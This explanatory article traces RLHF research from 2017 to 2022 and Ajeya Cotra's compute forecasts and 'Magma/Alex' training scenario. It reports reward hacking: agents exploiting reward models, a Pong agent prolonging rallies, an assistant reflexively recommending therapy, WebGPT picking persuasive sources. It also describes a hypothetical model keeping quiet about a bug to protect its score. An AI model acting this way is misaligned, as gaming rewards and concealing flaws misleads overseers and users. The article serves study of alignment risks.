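# Human feedback on diverse tasks: the training recipe that 2022 forecasts assumed for transformative AI

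## Training language models on human ratings, 2017 to early 2022

Human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT) is a recipe for training a very capable AI model, named by Ajeya Cotra in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* in July 2022. She called it the most straightforward way she could imagine of reaching transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, chiefly by automating science and technology. A developer would take a large neural network that had already learned to predict text and video, and train it further by trial and error on many kinds of difficult tasks. Human judges and automatic measures, such as the points in a game, would provide the scores. Cotra thought this path was more likely the sooner transformative AI arrived, though she said that her story of one company training one model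 was "not my mainline picture". Other writers on AI risk adopted the recipe or assumed something close to it. Cotra extrapolated it from techniques that already worked, assuming more varied and difficult tasks, more and better data, and a larger model.

### Pretraining and imitation

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, developers run an enormous amount of text through the network and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives more probability to the token that really came next. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) started from models pretrained on 200 to 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. GPT-3, on which OpenAI built its next few systems, had 175 billion parameters.

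Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge but does not train it to do what a user wants. When Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, it produced a list of further story assignments (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The list was useless as a reply, though it was a reasonable prediction of text, because one writing assignment often follows another on the web.

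Imitation training, also known as supervised fine-tuning, partly fixes this. People write the answers they would like to see, and developers continue the next-token training on those answers alone. The method has limits that more data would not remove. Stiennon and colleagues point out that the training objective does not distinguish serious errors, such as making up a fact, from trivial ones, such as choosing a different synonym. It also trains the model to copy poor demonstrations along with good ones. Someone must also be able to do the task to demonstrate it, and a model that copies people has no obvious way to become much better at the task than they are.

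### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model with rewards and needs no demonstrations. At each step the model receives an observation, takes an action, and sometimes gets a reward, which is a number. An episode is one complete attempt at a task. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that actions that led to a high total reward become more probable. Many versions count later rewards slightly less than earlier ones, which is called discounting.

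When a language model writes a summary of a post, the observation is the post plus the summary so far, and each action adds one token. The episode ends when the model outputs its end-of-text marker. In the setup that Stiennon and colleagues used, the model received one reward for the whole summary, with no discounting. A forty-token summary therefore involves forty actions but only one reward. That reward doesn't separate the good actions from the bad ones, so the algorithm needs a great many attempts to estimate statistically which were good.

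In a video game, the reward in reinforcement learning (RL) is the score. Most useful work has no score, and a hand-written formula will often reward something slightly different from what its writer wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be some function of the robot's sensor readings. A person can easily recognise a clean table, but RL systems of the time needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying someone to watch and score all of it would have been too expensive.

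### Learning the reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) reduces the number of human ratings needed by using a second network, the reward model. Developers train the reward model to predict raters' judgments of a modest number of outputs, then use it to score the far larger number that no person reads. Raters usually compare two outputs and pick the better one, because Christiano and colleagues found that people are much more consistent when they compare outputs than when they give absolute scores.

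Suppose the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B). A standard statistical model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, turns the gap between the scores into a probability:

P(raters prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the scores are equal, the prediction is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the predicted chance that raters prefer A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 1 / 1.368, or about 73%. A two-point gap raises it to 88%. Chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' Elo points giving the chance that one beats the other. Only the gaps affect the predictions, so developers can set the zero point anywhere. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero.

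To fit the reward model, developers minimise this quantity, averaged over all the comparisons they have collected:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the reward model scores the preferred answer one point above the other, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if it scores it one point below. Minimising the loss raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's, and the gap grows wider where raters choose consistently.

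The last stage is RL on the reward model's scores, with one correction. Write x for the prompt, y for the response, π for the model in training and π₀ for the model as it was when RL began. The training algorithm maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

The second term penalizes drift from the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The log ratio, averaged over the model's own outputs, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05 in their main runs. At that setting, a summary that has become 1,000 times more likely than it was under the starting model loses 0.05 × log 1,000, or about 0.35 points.

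The penalty matters because a reward model is reliable only on outputs similar to those raters have seen. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training a series of models against an early reward model, with progressively weaker penalties, and asking raters to compare the results with human-written summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, raters liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

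### Robots, summaries and web research, 2017 to 2021

The 2017 project, a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, used simulated-robot tasks and Atari games rather than language. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight of the robot tasks and seven of the games, hiding the true score from them. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the clip in which better things happened, taking three to five seconds per pair. Meanwhile, the agent kept playing and learning from the current reward models, and the software selected pairs of clips on which the models disagreed, because human answers would be most informative there.

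With 700 human comparisons per robot task, the agents nearly matched agents that had trained on the true score. Atari games were harder, and results were mixed even with 5,500 comparisons per game. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, but in the driving game Enduro it did better than a comparable agent with access to the true score, apparently because raters gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car. Rating took between thirty minutes and five hours of human time per task and covered less than 1% of what the agents did.

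Unlike those tests, the backflip had no true score to check against. The researchers answered 900 queries in under an hour to teach a simulated one-legged robot to flip over, land upright and do it again. They saw no clear way to write a reward for this behaviour by hand. The approach was attractive because it let people teach behaviour they could recognise but not demonstrate.

The same paper describes an early case of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. When the researchers gathered all their comparisons before training rather than during it, the reward model captured only part of the goal. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to very long rallies. Collecting new ratings of the agent's current behaviour during training largely prevented this. The reward model scored every moment of play, and a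 clip's score was the sum of its moments, so nobody had to judge a whole game.

Stiennon and colleagues, at OpenAI, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. An earlier OpenAI attempt had produced summaries that the raters liked but the researchers thought were poor, so this time the researchers trained the raters on shared examples, answered their questions in a chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest performers. On a subset of comparisons, where chance agreement would be 50%, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, no worse than the 73% rate at which researchers agreed with each other.

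The project gathered 64,832 comparisons, and the RL runs lasted a million episodes, about fifteen per comparison. Raters preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For an imitation-trained model ten times larger, the figure was 43%. Some of the gain came from length, since the models had learned to write longer summaries, which raters tended to prefer. Correcting for length lowered the preference rate by about 5 points, but raters still preferred the summaries of the larger feedback-trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, about 65% of the time. That model also summarised news articles well without any training on news. Although the summaries were shorter than 48 tokens, training took a lot of labour and compute for the time. The training set required thousands of hours of raters' work, and the larger model's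 RL run took about 320 GPU-days.

WebGPT (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) was the first of these systems to do something that looks like research. It was GPT-3 with a text-only web browser. At each step, the model saw a written description of the current page and issued one command: run a search, follow a link, scroll, find some text, or quote a passage. After at most 100 commands, it wrote an answer that drew on the passages it had quoted. Nearly all the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

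Judging a paragraph-long factual answer takes much longer than judging a video clip. The 56 contractors, most of whom had at least an undergraduate degree, spent about ten minutes on each comparison and about fifteen on each demonstration. The quotations were mainly there to help them judge the answers. Nakano and colleagues asked raters whether a reliable source supported each claim or whether it was common knowledge. They did not ask whether the claim was true, because checking that would have required independent research. Raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. Nakano and colleagues recognized the procedure's weakness, which is that a model can learn to choose whichever sources a rater will find convincing.

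Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons. Raters preferred the best model's answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. That model was trained by imitation, without reinforcement learning. It wrote 64 answers to each question, and the reward model picked one. WebGPT is therefore a success for RLHF, as people often call it, only in a loose sense. Raters preferred answers selected this way to the imitation-trained model's unaided answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from RL, and combining the two methods was hardly better than selection alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that selection uses more computing power on each question and lets the system visit many more pages and judge with hindsight. WebGPT was the one project where episodes ran to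 dozens of steps, and it provides little evidence that RL itself was responsible for the results.

### Two general assistants, 2022

The systems up to this point each did one kind of thing. InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in March 2022, took whatever customers typed. Ouyang and colleagues drew most of their prompts from people trying out earlier versions of the model, and hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. Training went through three stages:

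- Imitation training used about 13,000 prompts, with answers that the contractors wrote.
- Reward-model training used about 33,000 prompts. For each one a contractor ranked between four and nine responses, which yields anywhere from 6 to 36 pairs.
- Reinforcement learning used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, and the reward model supplied every score.

The RL stage also mixed in some ordinary pretraining, because without it the model got worse at several standard language tests.

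The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had contributed no training data, agreed among themselves 77.3% of the time and liked the InstructGPT models about as much, so the models had not merely learned the tastes of the 40 original contractors. Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, with 175 billion. At equal size they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a well-chosen set of examples in its prompt. The comparison tested how well the models followed instructions, which pretraining had not aimed at, on prompts that people had written for an instruction-following model. It did not show that the small model knew more than GPT-3. The RL training of the largest InstructGPT model used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

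The contractors labelled 45.6% of the prompts as open-ended writing, 12.4% as general questions and 11.2% as requests for ideas. The rest were chat, rewriting, summarising and a few smaller categories. Over 96% of the prompts were in English. This was a wide range of tasks by the standards of 2020, and the variety seems to have mattered. Ouyang and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-3 on two large collections of academic language tasks, FLAN and T0. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. One of their explanations was that academic collections favour tasks with answers a computer can easily mark, whereas most customers wanted writing and ideas.

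InstructGPT could also answer questions about computer code and follow instructions in languages other than English, though both were rare in its feedback training. The evidence was a handful of examples, with no measurements. It still gave some reason to hope that training on many tasks would carry over to new ones, which matters because nobody can pay people to supervise every task a model might perform. The model also made simple mistakes, such as offering several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

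In April 2022, Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded the year before, described its own assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with models of up to 52 billion parameters. At each turn they chose between two possible replies, and a typical conversation gave about four comparisons. Some workers asked for help and picked the more helpful reply, while others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. This produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. The team did not train the models to imitate human-written answers. For about five weeks, it retrained the reward models and the assistant roughly once a week and had workers rate the new versions, so that the ratings kept up with the model's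 improving output, much as the Pong result had suggested they should.

Bai and colleagues gave their workers few instructions, mostly letting them decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful. They vetted workers by the quality of their writing and did not check their judgments. Workers agreed with researchers about 63% of the time, well below the figures OpenAI had reported. They did little fact-checking and often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. Even so, the workers preferred the final assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warned against reading much into that number because nobody in the test was trying to make the model fail.

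The Anthropic team also tested how reliable the reward model was. The formula that converts a difference in scores into the probability that a worker prefers one reply was very accurate for ordinary replies, at least when the reward model had trained on helpfulness data alone, but less accurate at high scores. To investigate, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and ran RL against one while using the other as an independent check. The two agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for RL gave higher scores than the independent one, a sign that the assistant was learning to exploit that model's quirks. Reward models were also less accurate on better output. They predicted workers' choices 74% of the time on replies from the earliest models and 67% on replies from the latest. At one stage the assistant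 had learned to recommend therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure, because a bland, cautious reply was an easy way to score well on harmlessness.

### How far the proven cases reached

The ingredients of the recipe already existed, and Cotra cited models that follow instructions and models that search the web as evidence. But these models were far from the one Cotra had in mind, which could do everything a scientist does at a computer. No system had yet combined long episodes with varied tasks. The longest episodes in any of the language projects were WebGPT browsing sessions, which took a person about 15 minutes and were always for answering a question. The two assistants of 2022 handled the widest range of tasks, but each of their episodes was a single reply.

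| Work | Who rated | Range of tasks | Length of an episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Contractors with brief instructions; the authors for new behaviours such as the backflip | Eight simulated-robot tasks and seven Atari games, each with its own agent | A stretch of simulated play, of which raters saw clips lasting 1 to 2 seconds |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Contractors, with close supervision by researchers | Summarising Reddit posts | One summary of fewer than 48 tokens |
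| Nakano and colleagues, 2021 | 56 contractors, most with a degree | Answering questions, nearly all from one Reddit forum | Up to 100 browsing actions and a written answer; about 15 minutes' work for a person |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | About 40 contractors who had passed a screening test | Customers' text requests, almost half of them for open-ended writing | One response to one prompt |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Crowdworkers, about 20 of whom supplied most of the data | Open-ended text conversation, including attempts to provoke harm | One reply within a conversation |

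## The 2020 compute forecast and the length of training tasks

In 2020, two years before she described the recipe, Cotra published a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, that tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model. She was then working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The estimate depended heavily on how long a model would have to work before anyone could tell whether it was doing well. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

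Cotra estimated separately how much computation training would take with the methods of 2020 and when a developer could afford it. She counted computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ of them. For a transformative model, she used biology as a guide. One of her six reference points, or anchors, was the computation that a human brain performs between birth and the age of 32. Another was all the computation in animal nervous systems since neurons first evolved. After adjustments, these two anchors gave medians of 10²⁸ and 10⁴¹ FLOP. She put 65% of her weight on three anchors based on how much experience a neural network of roughly brain-like power would need. When she released the report, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that many of the numbers were still in flux.

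### Effective horizon length

Effective horizon length is the amount of experience it takes, on average, to tell whether a small change to a model made it better or worse. Cotra measured it in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second. A language model processes three or four words in that time, according to a summary of the report by the research group Epoch AI. A model that reads a thousand times faster than a person gets through a thousand subjective seconds in each second of clock time.

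In an interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra explained horizon length more simply as what counts as one data point. A language model predicts a word and immediately gets feedback. A model learning the strategy game StarCraft might play for ten minutes before it wins or loses. A model learning college mathematics might spend an hour on a problem before checking the answer in the back of the book. In evolution, a data point is an animal's life until it reproduces or fails to. Cotra ranked horizon length as the second most important number in her forecast, after the computing power of the brain.

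The horizon can be much shorter than an episode. A game of Dota 2 takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's Dota system learned to play very well with a horizon of about two minutes. It was so good at fast combat that its mediocre long-term strategy didn't matter much. Cotra expected that a model that answers customer service calls could also learn with a horizon shorter than its episodes. A call lasts several minutes, but much of what the model has to learn is how to produce sensible English and respond to what the customer has just said.

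Effective horizon length also differs from the length of task that a finished model can do, which the evaluator METR measures with its "time horizon". A model can learn from short tasks and then do longer ones. In Cotra's example, a large enough model trained on arithmetic problems of increasing size would probably learn rules that work for numbers of any size. But the two ideas are related. In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project uses Cotra's concept to explain that models struggle with long tasks because companies train them mostly on short ones, which are cheap to run and easy to grade.

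Some readers found the concept confusing. One asked what the units were, since Cotra defined the horizon as an amount of data, measured it in seconds, and then used it in a formula that requires seconds per data point. The reader also called the conversion from data to seconds a leap of faith and couldn't see why the formula needed a definition about small changes to a model. The subjective second does provide a conversion, and Cotra's explanation to Filan fits the formula better than her formal definition does. Under the formal definition, noisy scores are one reason for a long horizon, but in the interview Cotra kept noise separate. Her reason was that a developer can deal with noise by running more attempts in parallel, whereas a model has to go through the steps of a long task in order.

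Another commenter argued that the horizon should be defined for each task rather than for each model. Otherwise, nothing in the formula would make a personal assistant harder to train than a summariser of the same size. On this reading, Cotra could define the horizon for a model only because she assumed that the model trains on a single task. The definition fits poorly when a developer pretrains a model on one task and then trains it on another, as the recipe does.

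### The formula

For the neural-network anchors, Cotra estimated training computation as a product:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the computation the model performs per subjective second. Cotra's central estimate was 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her estimate for the human brain, because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than evolution's.
- H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds per data point.
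- P is the number of parameters. Her central estimate was 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a brain.
- K and α convert parameters into the number of data points needed. Cotra used about 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α, so doubling the number of parameters raises the data requirement by about 74%.

Cotra applied the formula to a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour, 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and about 3 billion parameters, which would put the model somewhere between a bee and a mouse. The number of data points is 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8, or about 65 billion, and each is an hour of play. Multiplying 65 billion by 3,600 seconds and by 10¹¹ gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost $200 million in 2020. (The report prints 10¹¹ where the parameter count belongs, but its total matches 3 billion parameters.)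 Cotra thought this cost could explain why nobody had built such a model. With a horizon of one second, the cost would be less than $60,000.

For a transformative model, the central estimates give 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8, or about 650 trillion data points. If each one took an hour, training would involve 74 billion years of experience. One commenter's estimate of 22 trillion data points would still involve 2.5 billion years.

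Training could still finish in a reasonable amount of calendar time, because many copies of a model can work in parallel and much faster than people do. People can't speed up in the same way, so Cotra expected that human interaction could supply only a tiny proportion of the data in a run with very long horizons. Holden Karnofsky wrote on the blog Cold Takes that even a developer with enough computing power might find it prohibitively difficult to set up a huge number of tries at a task such as scientific research.

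The data requirement may be too low. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (March 2022), DeepMind researchers found that data should grow in direct proportion to parameters, which makes α equal to 1. Jacob Hilton calculated, in a comment on a post by nostalgebraist, that a transformative model 100,000 times larger than existing ones would therefore need ten times more computation than Cotra had estimated.

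Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) then tested the horizon term in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* by training networks to label handwritten digits. Each guess earned an immediate reward and had no effect on the next digit. The researchers made the task artificially harder by having the training algorithm give earlier guesses some of the credit for each reward, over a horizon they varied from 1 to 256 steps. The number of guesses needed to reach 99% accuracy was close to a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon, although the fit was worse at short horizons. When the horizon is long, the fixed amount hardly matters, so doubling the horizon roughly doubles the data needed, as Cotra had assumed.

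This is good evidence for one part of the problem, working out which action deserves the credit. Hilton and colleagues point out that they didn't study exploration, where a model has to find a strategy that earns any reward at all. It is also unclear how far a formula fitted to some tasks applies to others. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no such formula holds for arbitrary reinforcement learning tasks.

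### Short, medium and long horizons

Cotra divided the possible horizons into three ranges and spread the probability evenly across each on a logarithmic scale.

| Case | Range in subjective seconds | Middle of the range | Median training computation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 1,000 | 32 seconds | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Medium | 1,000 to 1 million | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
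| Long | 1 million to 1 billion | 1 year | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |

These figures come from the text of Cotra's report. Epoch AI's summary gives the short case a median of 10³² and a weight of 15%, and the long case a median of 10³⁷ and a weight of 20%. Cotra used a probability distribution for each term, so multiplying the central estimates only roughly reproduces her medians.

Cotra took the long case seriously because she thought a transformative model would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Existing training methods were far less efficient. GPT-3 had trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of reading, and DeepMind's StarCraft system on 400,000 years of play. She doubted that researchers could design a much more efficient learning algorithm by hand, and thought they would more likely have to train a model to be a good learner, which is called meta-learning. Each data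 point would then be an attempt to master something difficult from scratch, which might take months. Evolution had produced efficient learners through generations that lasted months or years.

Cotra also listed ways to shorten the horizon, including human feedback. Adults praise children for brushing their teeth or doing homework, so the children don't have to wait years for a reward. Raters who know which actions tend to lead to good results could similarly reward a model's actions immediately. Developers could also train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain them together, or choose work that naturally comes in short pieces, such as a venture capitalist's assessment of a single company.

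### Mixing short and long tasks

A training run can mix short and long tasks, and H is then an average over all the data points. The table below uses Cotra's central estimates for a transformative model and assumes that some data points last an hour and the rest one second.

| Share lasting an hour | Average horizon | Total experience | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,600 seconds | 74 billion years | 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
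| 1 in 100 | 37 seconds | 760 million years | 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| 1 in a million | 1.004 seconds | 21 million years | 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP |

In the last row, the model still makes 650 million hour-long attempts, but they add less than half a percent to the training compute. If a model can learn most of what it needs by predicting the next word, and then needs relatively little practice on long tasks, training it takes thousands of times less compute than training on long tasks throughout.

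Cotra had heard several views about which mixture was realistic. Some people thought a model would learn nearly everything from prediction and need very little extra training to learn further skills. Others thought perhaps 1% or 10% of the data would have to come from very long tasks, which would then account for most of the training compute.

A third view was that skills learned on short tasks partly carry over to longer ones, so each step up in length needs fewer examples. Cotra modelled this with ten lengths, from one second to a billion seconds (32 years), each ten times the last. A fraction q of the data goes to the shortest length, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes when q is 0.8 and 4.4 years when q is 0.2. Even when q is 0.8, the longest tasks account for more than half of the average, although they make up only about one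 in two million data points. Cotra started out closest to the second view and ended up very uncertain. She thought that different intuitions about this question explained much of the disagreement over when transformative AI would arrive.

### The August 2022 update

In August 2022, a month after describing the recipe, Cotra revised her forecast. She raised the probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and moved her median estimate for its arrival from about 2050 to about 2040. One of the main reasons was that she now expected a shorter horizon.

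In 2020 Cotra imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She later thought that automating most of the work in machine learning research and engineering would be enough, because faster AI research would soon lead to systems that could automate the rest of science. A model could do this work without being especially quick to learn new skills. It could write code similar to that in its training data, which might include public and private code, programmers' recorded keystrokes and code written by earlier models. Cotra also noted that most of the reasoning behind a program shows up in the program itself, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation that went into it.

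One reader objected that much AI research is limited by computing power rather than labour, so automating the labour might speed it up less than Cotra expected.

Cotra had not concluded that meta-learning took any less compute. Language models could pick up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt, but she didn't think this was much evidence, because a model that starts translating into French after seeing two translated sentences has already learned both languages. She still expected AI systems to become efficient learners eventually, but probably after coding models that learned less efficiently had greatly accelerated AI research.

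The other change gave significant weight to a horizon of about one subjective second, roughly that of GPT-3. The short-horizon case in the 2020 report had centred on 32 seconds. Cotra thought a forecast with so little training compute was most likely to come true if developers followed pretraining with reinforcement learning that needed many orders of magnitude less data than pretraining did. The last row of the table above shows the same pattern of compute use.

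### Later assessments

Scott Alexander reviewed the 2020 forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He thought Cotra had been right that progress would come mainly from more computation, and fairly accurate about spending and hardware prices. Her biggest mistake was underestimating how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. She expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200%. Including her other errors, she forecast that effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. With the measured growth rates, Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model gives a date of 2030 for human-level AI.

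*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that estimating the computation required was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. The 2030 date matches what many forecasters now expect, but that agreement doesn't show how much computation a transformative model needs. Epoch AI has also criticised Cotra's model for having so many adjustable parts that its estimates cover an enormous range.

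Alexander thinks the choice of horizon mattered little, because the extreme cases roughly cancel out and exponential growth crosses large gaps quickly. The arithmetic partly supports him. The short and long medians differ by a factor of ten million, a gap that effective computation would cover in about 13 years if it grew 3.6-fold a year, or about seven if it grew 10.7-fold. One commenter who put all the weight on short horizons in an adjusted version of the model got a median of 2041, about ten years earlier than before. That is a large difference for anyone planning around the forecast, though small given the range of computation involved.

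Alexander also argues that METR's results rule out the short case, because models can already do tasks that take people seconds or minutes and have not yet transformed the world. This confuses the two kinds of horizon. METR measures which tasks trained models can do, while the short case is about how much experience it takes to improve a model during training. A model that can do a day's work may have learned mostly from predictions that took a second each.

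## The recipe as set out in July 2022

Cotra explained the recipe through a fictional company, Magma, which trains a model called Alex to do research and development in fields such as chip design, biotechnology, materials science and machine learning. By the end of training, Alex should be able to do anything a scientist can do with an ordinary computer, including searching the web, writing emails, joining calls, using engineering software, writing code and training other models. Magma would then put a huge number of copies to work, perhaps millions.

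Cotra's story is simpler than what she expected to happen. Magma trains Alex from scratch in one giant run, keeps it off the internet until it is ready, and releases it into a world that earlier AI systems have not changed much. She thought it more likely that progress would be slower, that several specialised models would divide the work, and that developers would train them continuously for years, mostly on real jobs. But she put the chance of transformative AI within ten years at more than 5%, and the simple story fits an early arrival best.

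She also adopted three premises to isolate the question she cared about, though she did not believe all of them. First, Magma races to build the most powerful model it can and does not hold back from building a dangerous one. Second, the recipe scales far enough that larger models and harder tasks eventually produce a system that can advance science by itself, with no change to the basic method. Third, Magma's safety effort is naive. It takes basic and obvious steps to make Alex behave well in everyday situations but does little about the possibility of a takeover. Cotra left the analysis of stronger precautions to her colleague Holden Karnofsky. His *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis* reuses Magma and the recipe but gives the company six months to two years to prepare.

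### Prediction, imitation and reinforcement

Alex first learns to predict what comes next in many kinds of data, including text and video. It then learns to imitate people by taking the action a person would take after a given series of observations. For simplicity, Cotra treated each observation as an image of a computer screen and each action as a keystroke or mouse movement. The training data for imitation might be screen recordings and keystroke logs from the laptops of Magma's staff. After this stage, Alex uses a computer roughly as a person does, instead of pressing keys at random.

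The rest of the training is reinforcement learning. Each episode is a long string of timesteps, and Alex takes one action in each, though the action can be to do nothing. Rewards may come from a person, a game or another model. Training adjusts Alex to maximise the discounted sum of rewards between the current timestep, t, and the end of the episode, T. In standard notation, that sum is

G = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t)·r(T)

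where r is the reward at each timestep and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The sum stops at T, so an action earns nothing for benefits that appear after the episode is over, unless someone anticipates them in the score.

Long episodes need a discount factor (γ) extremely close to 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward 1,000 timesteps away is worth only 0.99^1000 of its full value, about one part in 23,000, so Alex would have almost no reason to work towards it. For a reward a million timesteps away to keep half its value, γ would have to be about 0.9999993.

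### Inputs, outputs and memory

In the *Appendices* to her post, Cotra sketched Alex as a recurrent network, which passes a running summary of what it has seen, called the hidden state, from each timestep to the next. Most leading language models were transformers, which look back over a window of recent input, but she found a recurrent network easier to picture.

At each timestep, Alex takes in the new observation, its previous hidden state and any memories it has retrieved from a long-term store. It then produces four things:

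- an action, such as a keystroke;
- a request to save something to the long-term store, and another to fetch something from it;
- a prediction of the final reward for the episode;
- a prediction of the next observation.

Alex learns how the computer responds to its actions by predicting the next observation. Predicting the final reward helps it connect a decision with its eventual effect more quickly. If that works well, the effective horizon of training could be much shorter than an episode.

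Alex needs the long-term store because recurrent networks have trouble retaining information over very long periods. The store is empty when an episode begins and fills up as Alex works. Cotra compared this to the birth of a clone, which has inherited predispositions (the network's parameters) but no life experience. Alex can also write itself notes or set calendar reminders, as people do, and training would encourage this if it raised scores.

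She thought this exact design was highly unlikely to turn out right. Her argument depends only on its general features: some way to process a long sequence, memory that lasts through a long task, and inputs and outputs flexible enough for almost any work at a computer.

### Five tasks and their scores

Cotra gave five examples of training tasks. Most of them mix human judgment with something that a computer or the outside world can measure.

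| Task | What people judge | What Magma can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult maths puzzles, such as Olympiad problems | How close the answer is to correct | How quickly Alex answers; possibly also the computation used or the number of lines in the proof |
| Games, including chess, StarCraft, Go and poker | Whether the play looks sensible or intelligent to experts, and whether Alex cheated | The score, or the probability of winning |
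| Writing software | Bugs found in review, good style and best practice | How efficiently the code runs, and bugs that a compiler or interpreter catches |
| Answering questions on many topics | Whether the answer is truthful and helpful, with penalties for falsehood and overconfidence | Nothing |
| Advice on business decisions and new products | How reasonable and promising the ideas sound, with penalties for illegal or immoral plans | How things go when people act on the advice |

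In some games, Magma might deliberately give Alex a chance to cheat without its opponent noticing, then score a dishonest win far below an honest loss. Only the business task has to wait for events in the outside world. In retrospect, it is a little surprising that Cotra had people judge the answers to the maths task, since a computer can often check them.

In an invented example of an episode of the software task, the instruction on Alex's screen is to write a program that merges two lists of customers and removes duplicates. Alex opens the files, starts an editor and types, seeing the updated screen after each keystroke. It runs the program, gets an error message, fixes the faulty line and tries again. None of these actions earns a reward. After 20,000 timesteps, Alex submits the program and the episode ends.

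Magma's software now runs the program on 20 test cases and times it. A programmer reads the code, looks for bugs that the tests missed and scores its quality. Suppose the program passes 18 tests, which is worth 0.9, and gets 0.8 for speed and 0.7 from the programmer. If Magma weights the three equally, the reward is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 3, or 0.8. If Alex usually gets 0.6 on similar tasks, training makes the actions in this episode more likely in future.

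Now suppose Alex realises that when two customers share a name and a birthday, the program will delete one of them. None of the tests covers this case. If Alex points out the problem, the reviewer lowers the quality mark to 0.6 and the reward falls to about 0.77. If it keeps quiet, the reward stays at 0.8. The difference is small, but training pushes Alex towards keeping quiet whenever a similar choice comes up. In a comment below her post, Cotra argued that in basically every complex episode, Alex could do slightly better by thinking about the reward and being slightly less than forthright.

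### The meaning of "baseline" and "human feedback"

Cotra called this version of the recipe "baseline" because it combined only techniques that had already produced state-of-the-art models. Developers had used prediction to train GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E. DeepMind had used imitation to prepare its StarCraft system for reinforcement learning. Developers had also used human feedback to train models to follow instructions and search the web, and automatic scores to train many game-playing programs. Cotra thought a team might be able to start training such a model right away if it had a suitable untrained network, enough computation, and money to pay a great many people to write and judge tasks.

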